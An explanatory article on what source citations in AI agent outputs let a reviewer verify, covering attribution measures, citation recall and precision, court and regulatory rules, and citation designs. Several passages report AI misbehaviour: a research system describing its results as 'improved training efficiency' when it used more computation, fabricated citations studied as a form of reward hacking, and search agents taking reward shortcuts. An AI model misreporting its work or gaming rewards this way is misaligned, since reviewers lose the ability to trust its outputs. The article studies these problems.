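# Source citations in AI agent outputs and what they let a reviewer verify before acting

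## What a citation lets a reviewer check

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that works through a task in several steps using tools such as search, databases or payment systems, then returns a result or takes an action. Companies increasingly let agents recommend or carry out ordinary business decisions, such as paying an invoice, ending a contract or changing a price. Many companies also ask the agent to cite its sources so that a person can check the output before anyone acts on it.

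In an invented example, an agent in the accounts department of a furniture maker reads the inbox, the purchasing system and the ledger, and returns one line: "Pay Halden Timber £18,400 by 14 March. Source: invoice 2207, page 1." A finance manager must approve or stop the payment. She is the reviewer, the person who decides whether the company may act on the output.

A *claim* is one statement that can be true or false by itself. The agent's line contains at least two: that Halden billed £18,400 and that the money is due by 14 March. A *citation* points from a claim to a source offered as evidence for it, here invoice 2207. The *locator* is the part of the citation that gives the place in the source, such as a page (page 1 here), a clause, a table cell or a range of characters. The locator hardly matters on a short invoice, but without one a reviewer has to search a ninety-page supply contract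 for the evidence. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, had their test systems cite 100-word passages instead of whole web pages, partly because people can verify a short passage more easily. A cited passage *supports* a claim when a reader of the passage would agree that it contains what the claim asserts.

"Pay Halden Timber" is an instruction rather than a claim, so it is neither true nor false, which causes problems later.

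### Five questions, in order

Before she approves anything, the finance manager has to answer these:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Can she open the version the agent used?
3. Does the passage support the claim?
4. Is the source itself right, current and competent to settle the point?
5. Do the claims together justify the action?

A citation helps a reviewer a lot in checking whether a source exists. If an agent cites invoice 2207 and she can't find it in the inbox or the supplier's records, she can stop there. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes invented sources from real sources that don't support the claim. It reports that existing benchmarks for deep research systems (agents that search many sources and write a long cited report) scored whether sources supported the claims without checking whether the cited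 addresses existed.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test called Link Works, which gives a citation zero if the page is missing, times out or is behind a paywall. A zero can therefore mean that the source exists but this particular reader can't reach it. A link can also open a document that someone has edited since the agent read it. If the agent read a purchase order on Monday and a buyer amended it on Tuesday, the finance manager who opens it on Wednesday sees the amended version, and the link alone doesn't show that it changed. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent store an identifier, a link or document number, the excerpt and a timestamp for each source. The excerpt and timestamp let a reviewer notice that the text has changed.

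Citations exist to answer the third question, whether the cited passage supports the claim. With a working pointer and a locator, the finance manager can compare the two. She still has to make that comparison, because a working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. Onweller and colleagues found that the frontier models they tested gave working links more than 94% of the time, but the cited page supported the specific facts in only 39 to 77% of cases.

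### Support and truth

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), the standard framework in AI citation research for separating whether a source supports a statement from whether the statement is true. In this framework, a system supplies a statement *s* and parts *P* of a body of documents. The statement is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence.

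Before applying that test, the rater works out what the statement means in context and what time it refers to. For example, "he was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". If the rater cannot tell what the statement means, it fails without a source check. The time matters because "The invoice is overdue" is false on 13 March and true on 15 March for the same invoice.

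The test is strict about added details. In one example from the raters' guidelines, a system answers that the New York subway opened "in late 1904", which fails because the document gives only 1904, without "late". Some inference is allowed. For example, a birth date and an album's release date support a statement about the singer's age. Raters have to judge where inference ends and invention starts, and even trained raters do not always agree. Pairs of raters agreed on whether a statement was supported 88 to 92% of the time, depending on the task. They agreed somewhat less with the researchers' own consensus, at 78% and 86% on the two tasks where the researchers compared them.

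The framework deliberately leaves out the fourth question, and its guidelines instruct raters to ignore whether the source document is correct or trustworthy. Rashkin and colleagues call checking against a known source "a necessary but not sufficient step" towards good output, and they leave source quality to other measures. This was a sensible way to get a clean measurement, but a reviewer can't tell from a high attribution score whether the sources are reliable.

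A reviewer needs to check separately whether a source supports a sentence and whether it is a suitable source, because a citation can pass one check and fail the other. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) scored 761,495 citations from ten search-connected models on whether the sentence was faithful to the source, whether the type of source suited the subject, and whether the source's purpose fitted the question. On the same medical question, one model might cite a government health agency and another a personal wellness blog, and the two answers can look identical. Of all the citations, 22.2% failed on faithfulness alone and 19.8% on suitability alone, so a reviewer who checked only support would have passed the second group. The suitability score rates kinds of publication, not individual pages, and some of those blogs were no doubt correct.

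For business documents, "competent" has a narrower meaning, because it depends on the claim being checked. Halden's invoice is excellent evidence of what Halden is asking for but weak evidence of what the furniture maker owes, which depends on the contract and on what arrived. The citation helps here only by naming the source, so the reviewer can consider whether it is the right kind of document.

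A citation helps least with the fifth question. AIS does not apply to commands and requests, so it cannot be used to assess "Pay Halden Timber". A reviewer can confirm every claim supporting the recommendation and still have no reason to pay, because the goods arrived damaged and the buyer is disputing the bill. Citations attach only to what the agent wrote, so if the agent never mentioned the dispute, there is no citation about it to check. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) argues more generally that checking sources settles how a sentence relates to the materials but leaves open whether competing interpretations ever had a chance to defeat the conclusion.

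Rasheed and colleagues describe a case of this from The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes research papers. Its task was to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Its experiment raised accuracy but used 23% more computation and took 18% longer to run. In its paper, the system reported "improved training efficiency" and used the accuracy figures as its main evidence. The accuracy gain was real, but it didn't show the reduction in computation that the task called for.

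### Verifiable, verified and true

An output is *verifiable* if a given person can check it with reasonable effort. The definition specifies a person because people differ in what they know and what they can access. Rashkin and colleagues let raters set aside items that needed expert knowledge, such as a table of enzyme reactions, because a layperson could not judge them even after reading closely. Similarly, a finance manager with no login for the purchasing system cannot check a citation to a purchase order stored there.

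Checking citations also takes time. Practised raters in the same study took an average of 73 seconds to judge a conversational answer and 264 seconds to judge a news summary, where the source was much longer. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), an audit of AI search engines, reports about four minutes for each answer with citations. That is manageable for one payment, but a reviewer with 200 payments a day would need more than thirteen hours.

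Rasheed and colleagues call a research agent auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them. They would measure that effort by the average number of minutes a domain expert needs per claim. That is a good measure, but comparing it with the effort of generation is awkward because an agent can generate a report in minutes for very little money, so on a literal reading almost nothing would qualify. Their own example compares the reviewers' hours with the hours the research would have taken by hand, which seems a better comparison. If checking the Halden recommendation takes as long as processing the invoice from scratch, the agent has saved no time.

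An output is *verified* once a person has checked its claims against the cited sources. A verifiable output can still be approved without anyone reading it. A claim is *true* if it matches the world, which neither verifiability nor verification guarantees. If an agent gives the right amount with no citation, the claim is true, but the reviewer cannot check it from the output. A claim that accurately copies a wrong figure from a real document is verifiable but false. Liu and colleagues write in their limitations section that verifiability is not factuality.

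The presence of citations is close to useless as a sign of accuracy, though people who buy or set up these systems tend to measure it. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that six chatbots told to cite sources gave at least one web address in 85 to 98% of their answers, but that citation rates did not track accuracy. Overall quality scores are not much more reliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that do research, observes that a long report can score well overall while individual citations remain unverifiable.

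### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu and colleagues defined the two measures that most of this research still uses. *Citation recall* is the share of claims needing a citation that their cited sources fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that help support their claims. A system needs both, because it could achieve high recall with low precision by attaching a huge number of pages to every sentence.

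Suppose the finance manager sends the one-line recommendation back and asks for reasons. The agent returns five claims with six citations.

| Claim | Cited source | What the source contains | Full support? | Citations that help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden billed £18,400 on 12 February | Invoice | That amount and date | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The billed price matches the ordered price | Invoice; purchase order | £460 a pallet on each | Yes, together | 2 of 2 |
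| Halden delivered all 40 pallets | Delivery note | 38 pallets received | No | 0 of 1 |
| Payment is due by 14 March | Invoice | That due date | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The company has not already paid | Ledger extract | Entries up to 31 January | No | 0 of 1 |

The arithmetic is then:

- Citation recall = claims with full support ÷ claims needing a citation = 3 ÷ 5 = 60%.
- Citation precision = citations that help ÷ all citations = 4 ÷ 6 = 67%.

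The price claim shows why precision needs a rule for partial support. Neither the invoice nor the purchase order proves a match alone, but together they do, so both count. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, precision is (T_fs + T_ps) ÷ N, where T_fs is the number of citations that fully support their claim. T_ps is the number that partially support it, counted only when the claim's citations together give full support and no single one does. Here, precision is (2 + 2) ÷ 6. The delivery note partially supports its claim, since pallets did arrive, but it isn't counted because no other citation accounts for the missing two.

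Other researchers use different rules for judging citations, which changes the scores. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training deep research agents, counts a citation as relevant if it supports some key points of the statement. Under that rule, the delivery note would probably pass, which would raise precision to 83%. Anyone quoting a precision figure should therefore state the rule used to calculate it.

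The unit of counting also matters. Liu and colleagues counted sentences because there is no clear linguistic definition of a claim, although a sentence like "Cups can be made of glass or plastic" contains two. They held that every statement about the external world needs a citation, however obvious, but exempted statements the system makes about itself. That exemption matters little for a search engine, but for an agent it covers sentences like "I checked the ledger for duplicate payments". No cited document can establish that the agent did this, so a reviewer needs an execution record, which is a log of the agent's steps kept by the surrounding software.

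Both measures also weigh all claims equally. The two claims that fail in the table are about whether the goods arrived and whether the company has already paid, and the decision would change if either claim were false. For the finance manager, a recall of 80% with the payment history missing would be worse than a recall of 60% with only minor details missing.

A perfect citation score also doesn't mean the answer is good. Gao and colleagues tested a shortcut that copied the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and cited that result. Its citation scores were almost perfect, but its correctness was low because the copied text covered too little of the question. The researchers score correctness separately for this reason.

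A perfect score does not mean the answer is true either. Suppose the last two pallets arrive, and the agent attaches a new delivery note and a ledger extract that runs to today. All five claims now have full support and all six citations help, so recall and precision are both 100%. But suppose also that a fraudster who had been reading Halden's email sent invoice 2207, using the right price and letterhead but his own bank account. The first claim matches its source exactly, but it is false because Halden billed nothing on 12 February. The finance manager will find that out only if she rings Halden on a number she already had.

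## Rules that require sources, checks or records

The finance manager could check by ringing Halden, but a citation doesn't make that check mandatory. In some fields, the law does require people to check. The rules that bear on AI outputs contain three separate duties: to show the basis of an output, to check it before relying on it, and to keep records of how it was produced. People often use words like "transparency" or "traceability" without distinguishing between these duties.

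A company can meet one of these requirements and neglect the others. For example, the finance manager can call Halden to check a payment for which the agent gave no source, and the company can log every file the agent opened without anyone in accounts ever reading the log.

### Showing the basis

The closest of these rules to a citation requirement is in US medical device law. It concerns clinical decision support software, which helps a clinician choose a test, a diagnosis or a treatment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that a 2016 statute removed some of this software from the legal definition of a device. Software outside the definition does not have to meet requirements that can include FDA clearance before sale.

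To qualify, the software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information and give its recommendations to a healthcare professional. Its maker must also intend it to let that professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

This condition applies only to software makers that want the exemption. A maker that doesn't want to show the basis can sell the software as a regulated device instead. The condition concerns what the maker intends to make possible, so it doesn't require clinicians to review anything.

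The FDA interpreted the conditions in 2022, in guidance that drew criticism, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). It issued new versions on 6 and 29 January 2026. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the later version, gives the current recommendations. They are not binding, and a maker can satisfy the statute some other way. The FDA recommends that the maker:

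- state the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- identify the input data the software needs, and its quality requirements;
- describe in plain language how the maker developed and tested the algorithm, including the data and the clinical results;
- show with each output the relevant facts about the patient, along with any missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

In one of the FDA's examples, software that suggests treatments for end-stage kidney disease does much more than name a source. It identifies the practice guidelines it uses, describes how the patient's details match their criteria, and flags any expected information missing from the medical record. An agent built this way would tell the finance manager which version of the purchase order it used, explain how the invoice matched it, and warn her that the ledger extract stopped at 31 January. She would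 learn of the gap in the payment history without opening the ledger.

The FDA also treats time as part of the condition. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis fails the condition however good its sources are, because a clinician in an emergency is unlikely to have time to review them. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion, which it expects to grow when people have to act urgently. For a similar reason, it wants makers to put the most decision-relevant information first and keep the rest available, so that the user is not overwhelmed. None of this applies to accounts departments, but a finance manager with 200 payments a day is also short of time to check sources, even if every link works.

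### Checking before relying

Courts have given lawyers the clearest duty to check their sources. The High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) deals with two English cases in which lawyers relied on invented court decisions.

In the first, a barrister acting for a man who wanted interim housing from Haringey council cited five cases that did not exist. One had a real reference number, [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin), which belongs to a case about a charity's business rates. Anyone who checked only that the number existed would have accepted the citation. In the same document, the barrister also claimed that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to provide accommodation during a review, whereas under the section a council "may" do so.

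The council's solicitor could not find the cases and asked for copies. The barrister drafted a reply calling the mistakes "cosmetic errors", and the law centre instructing her sent it. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. The barrister denied using AI to prepare the document, and the High Court did not settle whether she had. It said she had either invented the citations deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and held that either would be contempt of court. It referred her to her regulator but decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her supervision.

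The second case was an £89.4 million claim against Qatar National Bank. The claimant's side submitted 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge who was reading the papers. Many of the other cases did not contain the quoted words or did not support the point they were cited for. The client had done the research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking.

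The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official databases of legislation and judgments, before they advise a client or go to court. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's research, just as it would if a trainee had done the work. Courts can respond to a breach with costs orders, referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, referral to the police. The High Court said public criticism alone will rarely be enough.

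This duty binds lawyers in England and Wales and comes from their existing obligations to courts and clients. The judgment places no equivalent duty on a finance manager, but the court's account of what counts as a check is useful to her too, because the check has to reach a source outside the tool. The court describes an American case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a lawyer was ordered to produce cases that nobody could find. The lawyer asked ChatGPT to summarise the cases it had cited instead of looking for them.

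The High Court also considered three instructions that a tax tribunal had suggested giving the tool: cite specific paragraphs, so that a reader can easily check them; do not answer when unsure; and give the weaknesses of the case. The High Court did not think the last two would materially reduce the risk. It had no objection to paragraph citations, but called checking against an authoritative source "the critical safeguard".

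Sullivan & Cromwell, a Wall Street law firm, had policies on AI use and still filed false citations. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* that the firm's emergency motion of 9 April 2026 in the Prince Global Holdings bankruptcy contained fabricated and misquoted authorities. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that opposing lawyers flagged the errors, and quotes the firm as saying it maintains "comprehensive policies and training requirements".

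A partner apologised to the judge on 18 April. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that he attached a schedule of the errors and told the judge that the firm had re-reviewed its other filings in the case. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) attributes the errors to the firm not following its own protocols, while Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* reports that the firm's standard review process failed to detect them. Skipping a required step and missing errors during a review are different failures that need different remedies. The letter isn't a ruling, so it adds nothing to lawyers' duties, but it is good evidence that having a checking policy doesn't mean anyone has checked.

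### When the link contradicts the answer

Lawyers have to check because of their duties to courts and clients. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal considered whether an airline's customer also had to check.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out claims after travel.

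Moffatt bought two flights, from Vancouver to Toronto and back, for a total of CA$1,630.36. An Air Canada employee had quoted about $380 each way over the phone, but there was no evidence that the call covered retroactive claims. Moffatt applied for the refund within the 90 days, and the airline refused. In February 2023, an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed to the link.

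Air Canada argued before the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member understood the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

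Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected this too, because the airline had not explained why its bereavement page was inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt had no reason to know which part was accurate, so relying on the chatbot was reasonable. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which here meant that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its information accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

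The link worked and led to the company's own policy. Its only flaw as a citation was that the page did not support the answer. Moffatt could have discovered this with one click, but the tribunal did not put the burden of checking on the customer. A company whose agent gives customers false information should therefore not expect a link to the correct policy to protect it.

The decision would be much less help to a company that relied on its own agent and whose finance manager paid the fraudster behind invoice 2207. Moffatt was a consumer facing two conflicting statements from the same business, whereas the finance manager works for the business that runs the agent and has access to the contract and a telephone. *Moffatt* does not establish that she can skip the check, or that the company can recover its money from the agent's supplier. Recovery would depend largely on the supply contract,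 which the tribunal had no reason to consider. If anything, the tribunal's view that a business is responsible for its own tools counts against the company.

The decision also has limited legal weight. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court, but still treats it as a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Air Canada presented a weak defence and did not supply the part of its contract it relied on. The airline also gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so *Moffatt* may not have involved a language model. Another tribunal might expect more checking from a business customer with its own lawyers.

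### Keeping records

The finance manager needs a record to find out which version of a purchase order the agent read. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, quoted in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must meet this requirement. Separate articles require providers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems) to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

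The Act has two main groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and assessing a person's credit, and Annex I covers products under EU safety law, such as machinery. An agent that recommends payments to a timber supplier is probably in neither group.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the start dates are now 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Articles 13 and 14 are in the same part of the Act and follow the same timetable. The amendments did not change the wording of the three articles. However, for some regulated products, the European Commission may limit how the articles apply where other EU law protects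 people at least as well, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify the details.

Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 does not guarantee the record a reviewer would want. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists the three purposes the logs must serve: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping deployers monitor it in use. The European Commission's *Recital 71* likewise connects records with assessing compliance and monitoring after sale. On that wording, a log could serve all three purposes without showing which version of a document a particular claim was based on. A company that wants a more detailed record from its software supplier should write that into the contract.

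Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately, and it requires providers to supply instructions. A provider might use citations to meet the transparency requirement, but the article does not require them. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, which includes being able to disregard or override its output. This is generally a requirement about design, so a system can comply even if its users approve everything unread. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

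Two other parts of the Act apply more widely. The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes, and a voluntary code covers the marking of AI-generated content. A reader can learn from such a mark that a machine produced the text, but not where its claims came from. Article 4, as amended, requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. These measures could include teaching staff to open citations, but the article doesn't require that or guarantee any particular level of skill.

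### Where the duty to cite comes from

None of the rules described here requires companies in general to make their agents cite sources. Rules for a particular trade may go further, so a regulated company should check its own. Unless such a rule applies to the furniture maker, the citation requirement comes from a contract or company policy.

Whether a requirement comes from a contract or a company policy matters when something goes wrong. If a company's contract with the agent's supplier requires a source and a locator for every claim, the company can complain when they are missing, and the contract determines what it can recover. The same applies to a client whose consultancy delivers a report with false references, which has happened. A company policy mostly binds the company's own staff, so if a manager waives it, people outside the company may have no right to object.

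The writer of the contract or policy also has to decide which duties to include. "The agent must cite its sources" covers only the duty to show the basis for an output. If the furniture maker wants someone to open invoice 2207 before it pays, and wants to know afterwards what the agent read, it has to name the person who checks and specify the record to keep.

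## Writing a citation requirement and training agents to meet it

It is easy to write a policy that requires a source and a locator for every claim, but an agent can comply only if its software gives it something to cite. Agents attach sources in four main ways, each prone to different mistakes. Whoever writes the requirement should first find out which one the agent uses, because a well-worded requirement can't make up for a poorly designed citation system.

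### Four ways to attach a source

In the simplest design, the model writes the reference from memory. It produces an author, title or page number the same way it produces any other text, by choosing likely continuations one small piece at a time, without looking anything up. The reference for a famous paper or court case is often right because it appeared many times in the training data, but nothing in the design rules out errors. The design is also useless for the furniture maker, because invoice 2207 was never in any model's training data and a model without access to the inbox can only invent details about it.

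Asking a model for citations when it has no sources to cite can increase fabrication. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some were base models, which have only learned to continue text. Others had been through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the post-trained versions but not in the base ones, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. A request for a longer answer did not explain the rise. A company should therefore not demand citations from a model without sources.

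Most systems give the model sources before it writes. The software searches a set of documents, splits the results into numbered passages and adds them to the model's input. The model puts a passage number after each statement, and the software turns the numbers into links. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the research, calls this post-retrieval attribution and finds it in 58% of the methods that draw on outside evidence.

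This design prevents the model from citing invented sources, provided the software rejects any number that isn't on its list. The model can still attach the wrong number, cite a passage that doesn't fully support the claim, or omit the number. It also can't cite a document that the search missed.

How much of each source the model reads can also affect whether its citations support its claims. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, had a small model write 63 cited research briefs on a laptop and varied how much of each source it could read. The cited sources supported 45% of the cited claims when the model read 400 characters per source, and 58% when it read 1,500. Giving it the right papers instead of search results made no further difference to that figure. Search did determine which sources appeared, and with search results the model cited only about 40% of the papers it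 should have, however much of each one it read. In every main run, more than half the sentences had no citation. Software judged the support, and some earlier studies found that longer extracts made citations worse, so these figures may not hold for a larger model. But an agent that reads only the first 400 characters of a ninety-page supply contract will miss most of its clauses.

In the third design, the model points to an exact span of text and software supplies the quotation. Anthropic's *Citations* documents a feature of this kind for its Claude models:

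1. The developer supplies the documents and switches citations on for all of them.
2. The service splits plain text and PDFs into sentences. A developer can instead supply ready-made blocks, for example one for each row of a ledger.
3. As Claude writes, it marks the sentences or blocks it is citing in a standard format.
4. The software converts each mark into the cited text and its position, which is a range of characters for plain text, of pages for a PDF or of blocks for the developer's own divisions.

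Anthropic writes in a guide for developers that its citation feature will not point to a document or location outside the supplied sources, so a reviewer can rely on the cited passage being in the document that the developer supplied. Anthropic also claims, based on its own tests, that the feature has better recall and precision than prompting alone.

A valid pointer may still lead to a passage that doesn't support the claim. For example, an agent could claim that all 40 pallets arrived and cite the delivery note's line "38 pallets received". The documentation's phrase "the exact passages that support each claim" overstates what a pointer can guarantee.

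Several of the documented limits would affect an accounts department. The feature can't cite images or scans without extractable text, so it can't cite a photographed delivery note. If a developer asks only for structured data, as they might for an agent that feeds a payment system, the response may have few or no citations. Anthropic doesn't guarantee a citation for each extracted value and advises developers to check for one in their own code. The feature also doesn't work in Managed Agents, one of Anthropic's interfaces, so a company can't assume that every agent built on Claude has it. The pointer identifies a document only by its title and its place in the developer's list, so the company has to record which version it sent and when it retrieved it.

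The fourth design adds post-hoc citations, which the system finds after the model has written the answer. Software typically splits the draft into claims, searches for a source for each one and attaches the best match. Some systems then delete or rewrite claims that have no good match. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes a variant that traces sources through signals inside the model, and notes that the second stage requires extra computing.

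A second pass that draws on real search results also rules out invented sources, and it can flag a claim it finds no source for. However, software that searches for text resembling a finished sentence will tend to find text that agrees with it, and may never find the email that contradicts it. The agent may also not have used the attached source to produce the claim. Chaganti tested three repairs on short briefs: deleting weak claims, rewriting them and attaching different sources. All three raised the share of supported claims by similar amounts but lost some of the right sources.

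### Citing during or after writing

In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared citing while writing with citing afterwards on four datasets. They recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes work, and citing while writing for tasks where precision matters most, such as strict checking of individual claims.

Part of their case is a human evaluation by two library staff. They found every claim properly supported in 78% of outputs when citations were added afterwards, against 69% when they were added during writing. They also checked for citations that were fabricated or came from outside the dataset's own collection, and the rates for the two approaches were 37% and 41%. Even the lower rate is a reason not to rely on either approach for high-stakes work.

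The automatic scores are harder to interpret. "Citation correctness" combines precision and recall, both calculated by comparing the system's citations with a list of expected ones. It measures whether the system named the expected sources, not whether a passage supports a claim. The paper defines "coverage" almost exactly as it defines recall, yet one method scored 28% on recall and 62% on coverage for the same questions.

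With the most elaborate method of each kind, the results were:

| Dataset | Approach | Citation correctness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (factual claims to verify) | While writing | 94% | 27% |
| FEVER | Afterwards | 77% | 74% |
| ALCE (general questions) | While writing | 21% | 37% |
| ALCE | Afterwards | 42% | 75% |

The elaborate methods differ in much more than timing, so it is fairer to compare the two versions that used plain retrieval. In that comparison, citing while writing had higher correctness on three of the four datasets and citing afterwards had higher coverage on all four, so there is a trade-off and neither approach is clearly better.

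Saxena and colleagues also conclude that retrieval consistently improves citations. But in their ALCE results for citing afterwards, correctness was 88% without retrieval and 34% with it. The paper doesn't explain the difference. A drop this large suggests a problem with the measurement, because looking up sources should help a model cite the right ones. All but one of the methods used the same fairly small model, so a company with a larger one should test both approaches on its own documents.

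The sample prompt for citing while writing returns the source sentence word for word, whereas the one for citing afterwards returns only a link to a Wikipedia article. A reviewer can check the quoted sentence much faster. The difference comes from the instructions, so a company can ask for the sentence under either approach.

### What to put in the requirement

A useful requirement names the parts of a citation instead of asking for "sources". The furniture maker's could read:

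1. Put a citation directly after each claim that needs one.
2. Identify the source and its version.
3. Give a locator.
4. Quote the passage word for word.
5. Give the date and time of retrieval.
6. For a calculated figure, show the formula and cite each input.
7. Label any inference, meaning a conclusion that no source states directly.
8. Report any evidence found against the claim.
9. If there is no source, write "no source found" and list the places searched.

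The first item, one citation per claim, makes clear which sentences a citation covers. When Onweller and colleagues used software to analyse reports, they applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, because models often cite that way. A human reader also has to guess whether such a citation covers one sentence or five. A single citation can include more than one document, as with the price match, which needs both the invoice and the purchase order.

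Software should fill in the version and the retrieval time, because a model can make up a plausible timestamp as easily as a plausible title. Software should also fill in the quotation where the design allows it. If the model types the quotation instead, a simple text search can confirm that the words appear in the source.

Calculated figures need their own rule because the result may not appear in any document. Inferences may not appear in one either, so they need a label. The reviewer then knows to judge a step of reasoning and doesn't waste time looking for a sentence that isn't there.

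Asking agents for evidence against their claims is useful, but an empty entry may mean either that nothing contradicts the claim or that the agent never looked. A list of the agent's searches helps a reviewer tell which, and the reviewer can use the execution record to confirm that the agent ran them.

Agents need permission to report that they found no source, but this may not change much by itself. It had almost no effect on the models Naboulsi tested. Naboulsi contrasts this with work by Ren and colleagues (2026), who tested stronger models on science problems. There, more elaborate instructions that allowed abstention raised the abstention rate from zero to 27.3%. The company can do more with the output form. If a required source field accepts only document numbers, an agent that found nothing has no correct way to fill it in. The field should accept "no source found", and the payment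 system should then hold the payment until a person has looked at it.

### One claim with a weak and a strong citation

Suppose the agent reports: "The company owes Halden £17,480 on invoice 2207, £920 less than Halden billed." Here are two citations for that claim.

| Part | Weak citation | Strong citation |
|---|---|---|
| Source and version | Invoice 2207; purchasing system | Invoice 2207, original of 12 February; delivery note 881, signed copy; supply contract, version 3 |
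| Locator and quotation | None | Invoice, page 1: "40 pallets at £460". Delivery note, page 1: "38 pallets received". Contract, clause 7.2: "The Buyer pays only for goods received." |
| Retrieval time | None | 3 March, 09:14 |
| Calculation | None | 38 × £460 = £17,480; £18,400 − £17,480 = £920 |
| Inference | None | Clause 7.2 covers this short delivery |
| Evidence against | None | Email from Halden, 20 February: "All 40 pallets left our yard." |
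| Not found | None | No credit note or second delivery note in the inbox or purchasing system |

Both citations name real sources. With the weak one, the finance manager opens the invoice, finds £18,400 and can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or used something else in the purchasing system. With the strong one, she can do the sum in her head, see that Halden disagrees about how many pallets arrived, and ask the warehouse to count them.

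The strong citation is also long, and nobody will read such citations for 200 payments in a day. A sensible compromise is to require the full form only for decisive claims, those that would change the decision if they were false. For other claims, citing the document and page is usually enough. Someone other than the agent should decide which kinds of claim are decisive, because an agent that overlooks a dispute will not flag it.

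### How developers train models to cite

How well an agent meets such a requirement also depends on how its developer trained the model. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), an early attempt, was a version of the language model GPT-3 that searched the web through a text browser, collected quotations as it read, and cited them in its answer. People compared pairs of answers, and OpenAI trained the system on their choices. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) also learned from human judgements to support its answers with word-for-word quotations, and it could decline to answer.

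Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so much of the recent work uses language models as judges. This work uses reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained writes several answers to a question, software gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model learns whatever the reward measures, so the reward's details matter a great deal.

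Many developers have trained search agents by rewarding only a correct final answer. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) found in *Chaining the Evidence* that this encourages shortcuts. Suppose an agent is asked which supplier delivered short in February, charges £460 a pallet and has a contract that ends in May. It might find a supplier whose contract ends in May, skip the other conditions and still be right. It would then get the full reward without gathering the evidence a reviewer would need.

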